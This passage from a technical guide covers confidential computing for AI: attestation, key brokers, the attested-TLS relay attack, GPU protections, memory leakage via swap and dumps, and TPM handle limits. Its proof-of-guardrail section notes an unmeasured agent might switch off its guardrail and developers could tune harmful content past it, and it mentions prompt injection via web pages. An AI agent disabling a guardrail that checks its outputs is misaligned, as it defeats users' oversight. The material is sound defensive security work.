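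Once delivered, the secrets are only as safe as the software in the VM, which could also write a copy to disk through its swap file. The broker can refuse later requests but can't take back a key it has released. If the company stops trusting a software version, it can delete that version's digest from the policy, and machines that later start with that version won't receive the secrets. Machines already running it will keep serving the model until someone shuts them down, which in the licensing case is up to the customer.

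Updates are simpler than with a secret sealed to PCR values. The company adds the new image's digest to the policy before the rollout, without resealing anything on the machines. But every restart depends on the broker. If the broker is down, the VM boots normally but the model stays encrypted. An operator who sees this should look at the broker's log first, since it records which check failed.

### What the measurement leaves out

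Remote attestation lets owners verify the initial state of their workload (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues, 2025). The launch digest does not cover anything that enters the VM after launch or by a route that the processor doesn't hash.

Trail of Bits found two such routes in WhatsApp's system. The VM loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that made it run extra code and copy every message while the report remained valid. The second route was through the tables that the hypervisor supplies to describe the hardware to the operating system. A false table could have described a device with access to memory that should be protected. Meta fixed the first by strictly limiting what the settings may contain, and the second with a boot loader that verifies the tables.

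Containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, cause a more general problem. Kubernetes is a common system for starting containers across many servers. Confidential AI runs each server, or node, as a confidential VM. The report covers the node's image but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones it will run. Two unrelated programs on the same node therefore have the same launch digest, and a broker that checked only the digest would give either one the other's key. The company's broker also requires proof of the container image and its start-up arguments. The same image with different arguments gets no key, which is useful because an argument could make an otherwise safe program write the weights to a file.

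An owner can test for these gaps before trusting a system with anything valuable. The owner can start the VM with an altered image, container or configuration file, or send the broker last week's attestation report, and check whether the broker still releases the key. Trail of Bits says that such tests, with deliberately bad inputs, could have caught many of the problems it found.

### Extending the protection to a GPU

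A GPU is outside the processor that protects the VM, so the VM has to check it before sending it anything.

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPU verifies NVIDIA's signature on its firmware at startup and measures what it loads. In the design Meta describes, the VM then asks the GPU for a signed report and compares it with reference measurements from NVIDIA. Meta also hardcodes the allowed versions of some GPU firmware. If any check fails, the VM shuts down. The checking code is part of the VM's software, so a client that verifies that software can rely on the VM to reject a GPU that fails the checks.

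Once the GPU passes attestation, the VM's driver sets up a link to it encrypted with AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data. In confidential mode, the GPU locks its debugging port and performance counters, which a malicious host could otherwise use to read data or learn something about it.

The GPU's own memory holds the weights and prompts in plaintext. Meta acknowledges that Hopper does not encrypt this memory, which exposes it to probing and to cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads the data left in memory after a reset. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, so probing it is hard, and the GPU locks access to it during resets.

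NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is also unencrypted on Hopper, so when a model is too large for one GPU, its intermediate results travel between GPUs unprotected. Meta relies partly on NVLink's speed and on the lack of commercial equipment to tap it. That is a weaker assurance than encryption, because somebody could build the equipment. The next generation, Blackwell, supports encrypted NVLink, which protects data travelling between GPUs but not data stored inside them.

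How much confidential mode slows a model depends mainly on how much data crosses the link between the VM and the GPU. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but they cross once, when the model loads. A thousand-word prompt is only a few kilobytes. Consistent with this, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. A service that keeps swapping models in and out of the GPU would see a larger slowdown, since the weights would cross the link every time.

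### Private-inference services

In the licensing example, the weights are the secret and the machine's owner is the adversary. Several large companies use the same parts to keep the user's prompt secret instead. The company already has the weights, and the user's phone does the verifying.

Meta documents its WhatsApp service in the most detail. The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It then connects through a relay that another company operates, so Meta doesn't see the phone's IP address. A load balancer picks a confidential VM without receiving the user's identity, and the phone opens an encrypted connection to that VM and checks its attestation report. The phone compares the measurements in the report with a public log that Cloudflare maintains, and sends the request only if they match. After the session,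 the VM no longer has access to the messages. Meta also hides the size of some internal traffic, because size alone can reveal something about the content.

The relay and the log address risks that attestation can't. The relay hides the sender of each request from the load balancer, so an insider who had compromised one machine couldn't use the load balancer to send a particular person's messages there. The log makes it hard for Meta to deploy a special build in secret, because phones are programmed to reject software that isn't listed. Listing a build doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody still has to examine the builds. Trail of Bits reports that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce them.

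The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get many details right.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone to process, also uses a public log. Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple publishes every production build in the log, and that devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple designed the service around its own chips instead of rented confidential VMs. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, similarly runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators. Anthropic published a technical report on confidential inference in trusted virtual machines in June 2025.

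### How a relay gets around attested TLS

After verifying a report, a client must still check that the machine it describes is the one at the other end of the connection. Most services use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which many implementations send during the handshake.

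*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) analyses seven ways to tie the attestation report to the connection, modelling each in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on the logic of a protocol. None of the seven prevented a relay attack, in which an attacker passes off a genuine machine's report as its own.

The simplest of the seven methods puts only the client's random number in the report, which shows that the report is new but not who is at the other end of the connection. An attacker can intercept the client's connection, open another to a genuine confidential VM and pass on the client's number. The VM returns a valid report containing the number, which the attacker forwards to the client. The client sees a genuine signature, the right measurements and its own fresh number, so it sends its secrets over the connection to the attacker. The attack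 requires no broken hardware or stolen key. The July slides list Meta's service as a user of this method, and Trail of Bits describes the same method as the fix for the old-report problem.

A stronger method adds the server's public key to the report. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, both did this. The attacker can't substitute its own key, because that key wouldn't match the report, so it needs the genuine VM's private key to complete the handshake. Sardar and colleagues point out that the attacker could get this private key if it came from software outside the VM or leaked through a bug.

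The other methods use a second random number, a value computed from the client's first message, or a combination of these. None of the seven makes the report depend on the secret that the two ends of the connection share. Suppose the client and the attacker agree on the secret 17, while the attacker and the VM agree on 52. A report containing the client's random number looks equally valid on both connections. If the VM instead put a hash of the connection's secret in the report, it would hash 52, and the client, expecting a hash of 17, would reject the report.

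A related attack, diversion, connects the client to the wrong server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, trace it to designs that send an attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the client can check what software the server runs but not whose server it is. Fixing this does not prevent relay attacks.

### How serious the relay is, and who has responded

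NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare that score with lower ones for several hardware attacks on TEEs and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison proves little, since two of the physical attacks on their list have no score. Their count of more than a dozen published advisories also includes ordinary coding errors as well as the design weakness. According to one critical advisory, for example, Cocos AI could accept a report with an empty hash field.

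Cocos AI's developers accept the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, but that a good design shouldn't depend on that alone. They add that the auditors of Meta's service used no formal methods and missed the relay. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw affects one way of binding a report to a connection, not the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but describes the flaw accurately.

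The relay attack requires a leaked private key for the connection. An attacker who can extract that key from a VM's memory could probably extract the weight key from the same memory, so the relay would add little. The danger is greater when the leaked key can come from another machine. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes such a case, in which Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the expected software and firmware. An attacker could buy one suitable server, physically extract its secrets, and use them to impersonate a service in a guarded data centre, provided the attacker could also intercept the victim's traffic. This puts customers at risk even if they never used the compromised server.

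Other projects took months to respond. The official record of the flaw appeared in March 2026, but the Confidential Computing Consortium's project did not archive its vulnerable code until July 22, and one proposed standard was withdrawn by its writers the next day. In September, Privasys, another vendor, retired the use of attestation during the handshake in two of its software libraries. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a critical flaw in other Privasys software, which failed to check properly where data came from. Contrast's status is less clear. OffSeq limits the original flaw to Contrast versions before 1.16.0, while the September draft by Sardar and colleagues still counts both Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable.

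### Attesting after the handshake

As a fix, Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the TLS handshake first and attesting afterwards. By then the two ends share a secret that an attacker between two separate connections cannot match. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with an existing extension to TLS. The client asks for proof over the encrypted connection, and the server returns its report in a message authenticated with a key derived from that connection. The handshake stays the same. The client can also ask again later, which helps with connections that stay open for days.

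The proposal is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) adds a format for carrying the messages.

When attestation happens after the encrypted connection is set up, a program could mistakenly send its secrets before the report arrives. Paul Wouters raised this risk in a discussion recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, and doubted that a formal analysis of the protocol could rule it out. A key broker can avoid the mistake more easily than most programs, because it has only one secret to send and can withhold it until every check has passed. A chat application would need to ensure the checks had passed before sending any message.

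For operators who can't change their software, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation for each connection without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates. Its developers tested it on confidential VMs with processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

A broker can also encrypt the weight key to the public key in the report, as in step 5 above, and send it over any connection. An attacker who relays the report then receives only ciphertext. This protection still fails if the VM's private key leaks, so owners should also limit which machines the broker accepts.

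### Proving that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also support claims about what a program did. The developer of an online AI agent may say that a guardrail, a filter that checks for unsafe or false content, screens every answer. Users can't see whether it does, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's code or instructions to prove it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this situation. An open-source program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, which measures it. The program then loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE does not measure, and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a document containing the program's measurement m and a commitment

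d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's input and r is the response. The user computes m from the public source code, computes d from the conversation, and checks the signature. If everything matches, the known program produced that response to that input. The user can do this offline and learns nothing about the agent's private instructions.

The test system ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon's hypervisor isolates and measures the program there, so users have to trust the cloud provider, which a confidential VM is supposed to make unnecessary. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an external API, so the times below cover running the agent and guardrail software in a TEE, but not running a model there.

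| Task | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Creating the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. Response times varied widely between queries, so the percentages are rough, but a chatbot user would probably tolerate the delay. The price difference is larger, with the TEE server costing $0.192 an hour and an ordinary small one $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. Most of the difference comes from needing a bigger server, because the TEE has to hold the program's whole software environment in memory.

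Jin and colleagues also simulated cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This confirms that the code works as designed, but it would be surprising if a hash or signature check had missed such changes.

A dishonest developer has better options than tampering with the guardrail. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can experiment privately until harmful content gets past it. The developer can also generate many answers and choose which one to send, since the signed document doesn't show how many there were. The agent itself is unmeasured, and if it can run commands inside the TEE, it might switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which cannot run as code.

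Even an honest developer's guardrail makes many errors. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. The proof shows that this guardrail checked an answer, but it doesn't make the guardrail more accurate. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety.

### What a valid report does not prove

Attested code can still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a Sentry researcher received $150,000 for finding one in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. It was a path traversal, a common bug in which a crafted file name lets a program reach files outside its intended folder. Servers running that build would have presented valid measurements that matched the public log. Publishing the code helps outsiders find such bugs, but once one is found, the verifier has to stop accepting the flawed build's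 measurement.

An attestation report provides even less evidence of how a model will behave. If the measurement covers the weights, a client can confirm that it is using the model that somebody evaluated, but that model may still follow instructions hidden in a web page or give a wrong answer. Sardar and colleagues add that a report doesn't show whether an AI agent has permission for what it is doing, or whether anyone can stop it. A service that lets agents move money would need separate controls for both.

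An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is either. A genuine processor produces the same kind of report in a guarded data centre as in an attacker's garage, where the attacker can take the machine apart. Location matters because physical attacks can forge the report itself. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel TDX with a small circuit on the memory bus.

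*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation holds the machine. If the client trusts that organisation to prevent physical access, the proof also limits relays from attacker-owned machines. This restores some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was meant to reduce, but the client only has to trust the operator to guard the building and doesn't have to trust it to leave the data alone.

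More simply, a broker can accept only processors whose identifiers are on a list. Meta has restricted which processors its service trusts, and has published the identities of authorised hosts in external logs. The owner of a few servers can record the processor identifiers before installing the servers. A customer who rents capacity has to get the list from someone else, usually the cloud provider. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked how verifiers should obtain legitimate identifiers.

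## Keeping secrets out of swap, dumps and leftover memory

After a broker delivers a weight key, or a TPM unseals one, the key is 32 bytes in a program's ordinary memory. Access tokens and prompts end up there too. The operating system and the program's libraries make their own copies of memory, so a developer who handles a key carefully may still leave copies of it on disk or in another process.

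### How swap works

Operating systems divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates to locations in physical RAM. When RAM runs short, the kernel can take pages that no program has used recently, write them to an area of disk called swap, and reuse their RAM. If a program needs one of those pages again, the kernel reads it back into RAM. The access is slower, but the program gets the same data and the kernel doesn't notify it that the page was on disk.

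The disk copy can outlast the one in RAM. Suppose a program uses a weight key and then sits idle, and the kernel swaps out the page that holds the key. When the program later overwrites the key and exits, that erases the copy in RAM, but the copy on disk may remain, even after the machine is switched off, until the kernel reuses that part of swap.

### Other ways out of a program

Hibernation writes the contents of RAM to disk so that the machine can power off and later resume where it stopped. Servers rarely hibernate, but a developer's laptop might do so every night with an agent's tokens in memory.

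A crash can also write a key to disk. Many systems save a crashed program's memory to a file, called a core dump, so that a developer can look for the bug. The file includes any key the program had loaded. Crash-reporting tools may also upload the file, which copies the key to another machine.

A Unix program creates another process by forking. The child process starts with the same memory contents as its parent. To save time, the kernel lets the two share physical pages and copies a page only when one of them writes to it. Erasing a key in the parent after forking can therefore leave a copy in the child, because the kernel gives the parent a new copy of the page to overwrite and the child keeps the original. The child loses the old memory if it immediately starts a different program, such as a shell command, but a worker process that runs for weeks keeps the key in memory.

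Libraries and language runtimes also make copies. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured this in consumer software for running language models locally. They put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched the server's memory after it had answered. Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its marker. After twelve users had taken turns on one server, its memory still held 110 copies of markers from 11 of them.

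A debugger trace showed where the copies came from. The server parses the request, inserts the prompt into a template and builds new requests from the result, making another copy at each step. When text outgrows its space, the program moves it to a larger one and frees the old space without clearing it. The process keeps the freed memory for reuse, with the text still in it. Running part of the model on a GPU didn't help, because the parsing still happens on the main processor. After one such request, the host's memory held nine markers, and all nine were still there after ten idle seconds.

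The experiments used prompts, not keys, but an access token that an agent sends in a web request passes through similar code and probably leaves copies in the same way.

Some software also writes prompts to disk by design. Ibrahim and colleagues found markers in a plaintext log kept by LM Studio, a popular desktop application, days after the requests. Switching off one logging setting stopped this. They found no such copies from Ollama, a similar program. The llama.cpp server can save a conversation's state and restore it later, but it didn't check whose state it was restoring. In all 200 trials, one user with a valid login could load another's saved conversation.

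Linux normally clears a page of RAM before giving it to a different process, so leftover data usually stays within the process that wrote it. But a model server handles many users' prompts in one process, so a single memory bug could expose them all.

### Pinning a page

A Linux program can use the mlock system call to keep a range of memory in RAM, so that it doesn't go to swap. According to the Linux *mlock(2)* man page, the kernel locks whole pages, and the locks do not stack, so one unlock undoes all earlier locks on the same page.

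Together these rules can expose a key by accident. Suppose a program keeps two 32-byte keys, a weight key and a login key, in the same 4,096-byte page and locks both. After decrypting the weights, it no longer needs the weight key, so it erases and unlocks it.

| Step | Is the page pinned? | Locked memory that Linux reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the weight key | Yes | 4 kB |
| Lock the login key | Yes | 4 kB |
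| Erase and unlock the weight key | No | 0 kB |

The login key is now in an unpinned page, and the kernel may write it to swap at any time, even though no call returned an error. The program could avoid this by giving each key its own page, which is simple but wastes 4,064 bytes per key. It could also put all its keys in one region and keep that region pinned until exit.

Memory locking has three other limits. A forked child doesn't inherit its parent's locks. While the two share a page, the parent's lock keeps it in RAM, but the child's copy can go to swap once the parent unlocks the page, writes to it or exits. Hibernation also ignores locks. According to the Linux man-pages, suspend mode on laptops and some desktops saves RAM to disk "regardless of memory locks", though this doesn't apply to ordinary sleep, which keeps the RAM powered and writes nothing to disk. The third limit is that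 an unprivileged program can lock only as much memory as RLIMIT_MEMLOCK allows. Past that, mlock returns an error, and if the program ignores it, the key stays in memory that can be swapped to disk.

### Pinning a key, and pinning a model

Recent Linux systems commonly limit a process to 8 megabytes of locked memory. A 32-byte key for encrypting the weights takes up one page, so it fits easily. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 140 gigabytes, roughly 17,000 times the limit.

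An administrator can raise the limit, but the machine then needs 140 gigabytes of RAM that the kernel can't use for anything else. When memory runs short, the kernel has to swap out other programs or kill them.

Pinning the weights also has a smaller benefit than pinning the key. A stolen page of weights contains 2,048 of the 70 billion parameters and is nearly worthless alone, although many such pages could accumulate in swap over time. If a stolen page contains the weight key, anyone with the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model. It makes sense to pin the key first and protect the weights in some other way.

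A model that runs on GPUs needs its weights in the main processor's memory only briefly. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a server copies the weights from ordinary memory to GPU memory at startup and keeps them there for as long as the service runs. To load 140 gigabytes of weights, the loading program could decrypt one gigabyte at a time into a pinned buffer, send it to the GPU and reuse the buffer, so only one gigabyte would need pinning. If the model runs on the main processor, turning off swap for the whole machine is easier than pinning the weights.

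### Keeping keys out of dumps and child processes

Another call, madvise, can keep chosen pages out of core dumps. The Linux man-pages' *madvise(2)* entry lists an option, MADV_DONTDUMP, that excludes the marked pages whatever the system's general dump settings. If a library copied the key to an unmarked page, the dump will include that copy. For a program that handles valuable keys, turning off core dumps altogether is safer, though it makes crashes harder to debug.

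Two more options keep the key from a forked child process. With MADV_DONTFORK, the child doesn't get the pages and crashes if it tries to read them. With MADV_WIPEONFORK, the child gets pages full of zeros. If it wrongly went on using the key, it would encrypt data with 32 zero bytes, which anyone can guess, and this would be harder to notice than a crash because the encryption would seem to work.

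Linux 5.14 added a stronger tool, memfd_secret, which creates a region of memory that the kernel removes from its own page tables. According to Arch Linux's *memfd_secret(2)*, only processes holding the region's file descriptor can map it, and the kernel never writes it to swap. The kernel also blocks hibernation while any program has such a region open, whereas mlock doesn't stop hibernation from copying locked memory to disk. Because the kernel can't read the region, a program can't accidentally pass the key directly from it to a file or network connection.

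This protection has limits too. The region counts towards the same memory limit as mlock. A forked child inherits the descriptor, so it can still read the key. According to the manual entry, the call can't fully guarantee protection against the kernel, since an attacker who controls it could rebuild the page tables or start a privileged process to read the program's memory. The call was off by default before Linux 6.5, so older systems may not offer it. A cryptographic library that uses the key may well copy it, or values computed from it, into ordinary memory.

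### Erasing what is left

Freeing memory doesn't clear it, so a program should overwrite a secret as soon as it has finished with it. An optimising compiler can remove that step because the program never reads the overwritten memory again. C libraries therefore provide functions such as explicit_bzero that the compiler must leave in place. Python strings are immutable, so a program has no reliable way to overwrite a token stored in one. It can only drop the string, and the token stays in memory until something else overwrites it.

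Erasing known copies may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model server to clear some of the structures that held prompts, which cut the number of copies from 110 to 78 and the amount of recoverable text by 69%. They could still recover markers from the same 11 of 12 users as before, because one surviving copy is enough. The hard part was finding every copy, not keeping the server fast. Clearing the model's stored working state for each conversation changed response times by less than 0.6%.

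An AI server probably gains more from machine-wide settings than from careful handling of individual keys, because pinning a key in memory protects only the copies the developer knows about, while swap settings also protect copies the developer has missed.

The simplest way to keep secrets out of swap is to turn swap off. On Linux this also prevents ordinary hibernation, which stores its image in the swap area. Without swap, the kernel has less room when memory runs short and may kill the model server. The alternative is to encrypt swap with a new random key at every boot. The key exists only in RAM, so nobody can read the old swap contents after a shutdown. Hibernation doesn't work with this setting either, because the machine would need the lost key to resume. Neither setting stops core dumps or plaintext logs, and neither protects against an administrator who can read the running program's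 memory.

### Why a confidential VM's swap may be readable

A confidential VM encrypts its memory, but its swap file isn't encrypted unless someone has arranged it. With AMD's technology, a memory controller on the processor chip does the encryption (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026), so the guest's kernel reads plaintext, like any other code in the VM.

Writing a page to swap therefore works like this:

1. The guest kernel picks a page containing, say, the weight key, and reads it. The processor decrypts it.
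2. The guest copies the page into memory that it shares with the hypervisor. *VIA* (2021) explains that guests use unencrypted shared pages to exchange data with the hypervisor, which otherwise couldn't read what they send.
3. The host takes the data from the shared page and writes it to the virtual disk.

If the guest didn't encrypt the page before step 2, the host has the key in plaintext. The attacker didn't break any hardware protection, and the attestation report is still valid. Core dumps and log files reach the host in the same way.

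The host can't easily get the same result by swapping out the guest's memory itself. In a 2021 Linux kernel discussion, Lutomirski quoted another developer's view that swapping a confidential guest's memory would need the guest's cooperation. The guest's own swap file is therefore the more likely source of a leak.

According to Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs*, the temporary disk on these machines contains the swap file, and the host may be able to read it unless the customer opts in to encrypting that disk. Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ* adds that the hardware-backed protection extends to the Windows swap file only if the file is on the encrypted system disk. A customer who rents a confidential VM to keep the cloud company out could therefore still expose whatever the guest swaps out to the company's host by leaving temporary disk encryption off.

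The guest VM should generate the disk's encryption key itself. Red Hat's *confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes how a hostile host could prepare an encrypted disk in advance, keep the key, and give the disk to a new VM. For temporary data, Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk* describes a better arrangement, in which the disk's keys stay in the VM's encrypted RAM.

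Even well-encrypted swap is weaker than encrypted RAM. SEV-SNP detects a hypervisor that replaces a guest's memory with older data. Red Hat points out that standard Linux disk encryption doesn't detect this kind of replacement, so a host could save an encrypted swap block and restore it later, and the guest would read the old data as current. An experimental Linux mode detects altered blocks, but it accepts an old block if the host also restores the matching check value. With the default cipher, the host can also see when the guest writes the same data twice to the same place. A confidential VM that handles valuable keys is better off without swap if the machine has enough RAM.

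### Data left in GPU memory

GPUs have had a worse record than CPUs at clearing memory between users. The best-known case is Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024). GPU programs keep data they need repeatedly in a small, fast area called local memory. On several makers' GPUs, one program could read what another had left there, even across user accounts and containers.

The researchers demonstrated this on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with seven billion parameters. Each GPU operation leaked about 5.5 megabytes, for a total of about 181 megabytes per query. From this data, the attacker needed only the input to the model's last layer, which was about four kilobytes and fitted entirely in local memory. Because the model was public, the attacker already had that layer's weights and could repeat the final calculation to recover the answer, with occasional wrong or missing words.

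The attacker had to run code on the same GPU at the same time as the victim, so the attack matters more on a shared workstation than on a rented server with its own GPU. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected, and the researchers saw no leak on the NVIDIA and Intel devices they tested.

One AMD driver already cleared the memory after each computation, but it did so as a separate operation, and Trail of Bits noted that an attacker's program could run between the two. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish both the computation and the clearing before it runs anyone else's code.

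By the time the researchers published, Apple had fixes in its newer chips and Qualcomm had patched some devices, but AMD took longer. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode, released starting in May 2024, that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. Some consumer drivers were still awaiting the update in July 2025. Because the mode slows down shared GPUs, AMD leaves it off by default, so even with an up-to-date driver an administrator has to enable it.

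Related flaws have continued to appear:

- AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, concerns the GPU's much larger main memory. A malicious process could read what an earlier one had left there. Linux 6.10 contains a fix, and AMD lists its main data-centre GPUs as unaffected.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-46229 Detail* (2026) records that the part of AMD's Linux driver used for computing gave programs memory with old data still in it. The driver now clears memory before handing it out. The record mentions remnants of page tables, not other users' prompts, so the practical harm may have been small.
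- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) lists a flaw in how three AMD data-centre GPUs, including the MI300X, clean up shared registers. An administrator of one VM could access them from another. AMD rated its severity at 4.6 out of 10 and has fixed it in newer software.

These fixes separate one process or VM from another. They don't clear old prompts that a model server keeps in GPU memory between its own users' requests, so the server has to clear those itself. The weights can't be cleared while the model is running, since every answer requires them.

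### What an auditor can check

Most of these failures cause no visible problem. A model server with its weight key in swap still answers questions normally, so an auditor has to look for the leak directly. The most useful method is to plant a secret that is safe to expose, then search for it. Ibrahim and colleagues used identifiers with 122 random bits, which made a chance match very unlikely, and confirmed that each was absent before the test began.

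The auditor should do this on a test machine, with a fake key or token in place of the real one:

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Read the VmLck line in the process's status file while its keys are in use | It shows 0 kB, or drops to 0 kB after the program unlocks one key |
| Lower the locked-memory limit and restart the program | The program starts normally and reports nothing, although it can't pin its key |
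| List the active swap areas, and find out which disk each is on and who holds its encryption key | An unencrypted area, or one on a confidential VM's unencrypted temporary disk |
| Fill the machine's memory until it swaps, then search the swap area from outside the VM | The marker appears |
| Crash the program deliberately and search the dump | The marker appears, or the dump has already gone to an outside service |
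| Make the program fork, erase the marker in the parent and search the child's memory | The child still has the marker |
| Try to hibernate the machine | It hibernates |
| Send a marked prompt, wait, and search the server's memory and log files | The marker appears after the request has finished |
| On a shared GPU, fill local memory with a known value from one account and read it from another | The second account sees the value |

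On Azure, the temporary disk is usually /dev/sdb under Linux and drive D: under Windows, according to Microsoft. Searching from outside the VM matters for the swap test because the test should show what the host can read, and the guest reads its own encrypted disk as plaintext.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the marker. Software may have compressed the text or stored it in another encoding, such as Base64, so the auditor should search for common variants too. A search for the original bytes would also miss a key that survives only as values computed from it.

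GPU faults occasionally become visible without anyone testing for them. The AMD driver flaw from May 2026 caused crashes when several GPUs exchanged data, because newly allocated memory held old values instead of the zeros the software required. An operator could easily have blamed the crashes on an ordinary bug in the communication library.

If a real secret turns up in swap or a dump, the owner should replace the secret, not just delete the file, because a backup or crash-reporting service may already have a copy. Solid-state drives also often write new data to a different place and leave the old data behind for a while.

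## Managing TPM handles, failed commands and load

A signing key that stays in a TPM leaves no copies in swap or crash dumps. However, all the programs on a machine share the chip's small memory, and signing stops if that memory fills up. Signing also slows down badly when several agents request signatures at once. The errors can be misleading because they often appear in a program that didn't cause the problem.

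### Why a TPM holds so few keys

A TPM keeps loaded keys and sealed secrets, which the standard calls objects, in its RAM. Arthur and Challener explain in *Context Management* that TPMs have very little memory, largely to keep their cost down. Sakkinen and Tricca write in *TPM2* that a TPM has a few kilobytes, typically enough for about three RSA-2048 keys at once.

The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the profile for post-quantum chips, still requires room for at least three loaded objects, even though keys are getting bigger. At least two of them may be ML-DSA keys of the largest size the chip supports. An ML-DSA-87 key pair takes up 7,488 bytes in expanded form, so two could need about 15 kilobytes.

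When software loads an object, the TPM returns a transient handle, a temporary number such as 0x80000000. The first two digits after "0x" give the handle's type. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), 80 means a transient object, 81 a persistent one, and 02 or 03 a session. In Android's copy of the TPM code, the remaining digits of a transient handle give the object's position in a table of slots, so 0x80000000 refers to the first slot and 0x80000001 to the second.

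A handle refers to whatever object is currently in a slot, not to a particular key. Once software flushes an object from the TPM's RAM, the TPM can give the next object the same handle. A program that reuses an old handle could therefore sign with the wrong key. It can guard against this by checking the key's name before signing.

A persistent object stays in the chip's permanent memory, so software can use it without loading it first, but that memory is small. The draft profile requires room for nine persistent objects and, in its example, leaves only three for the operating system and applications. A machine with one release key could reasonably store it there, but a server with a separate key for each of 50 agents could not.

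### How sessions differ from objects

A session is a short-lived record that the TPM uses to authorise commands. An HMAC session lets a program prove that it knows a key's password without sending the password to the chip. A policy session collects evidence that a key's conditions hold, such as required PCR values. Sessions have their own limits, and the draft profile requires room for three in the TPM's RAM and 64 active in total.

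Software can move both objects and sessions out of the TPM to make room, but the rules differ:

| | Object | Session |
|---|---|---|
| What saving does | The TPM outputs an encrypted copy, and the original stays loaded until software flushes it | The TPM outputs an encrypted copy and keeps only a small tracking record |
| Handle after reloading | May change | Always the same |
| How often one saved copy can be loaded | Any number of times until the next reboot | Once |
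| What flushing does | Frees the slot, and the saved copy still works | Ends the session, and the saved copy no longer works |

The one-time rule stops an attacker from restoring an old session to repeat an authorisation. It also requires the TPM to keep some data about every saved session, which can cause a separate error.

### One signature, step by step

Suppose an agent's release key is stored on disk as an encrypted blob under the storage root key (SRK), and the owner has not made either key persistent. To sign a package, the build program does the following:

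1. It asks the TPM to compute the SRK from its seed. The SRK takes the first slot.
2. It sends the release key's blob. The TPM decrypts the blob with the SRK and puts the release key in a second slot.
3. It flushes the SRK, which has done its job.
4. It sends the package's hash along with a password or session, and the TPM returns a signature.
5. It flushes the release key and ends any session it opened.

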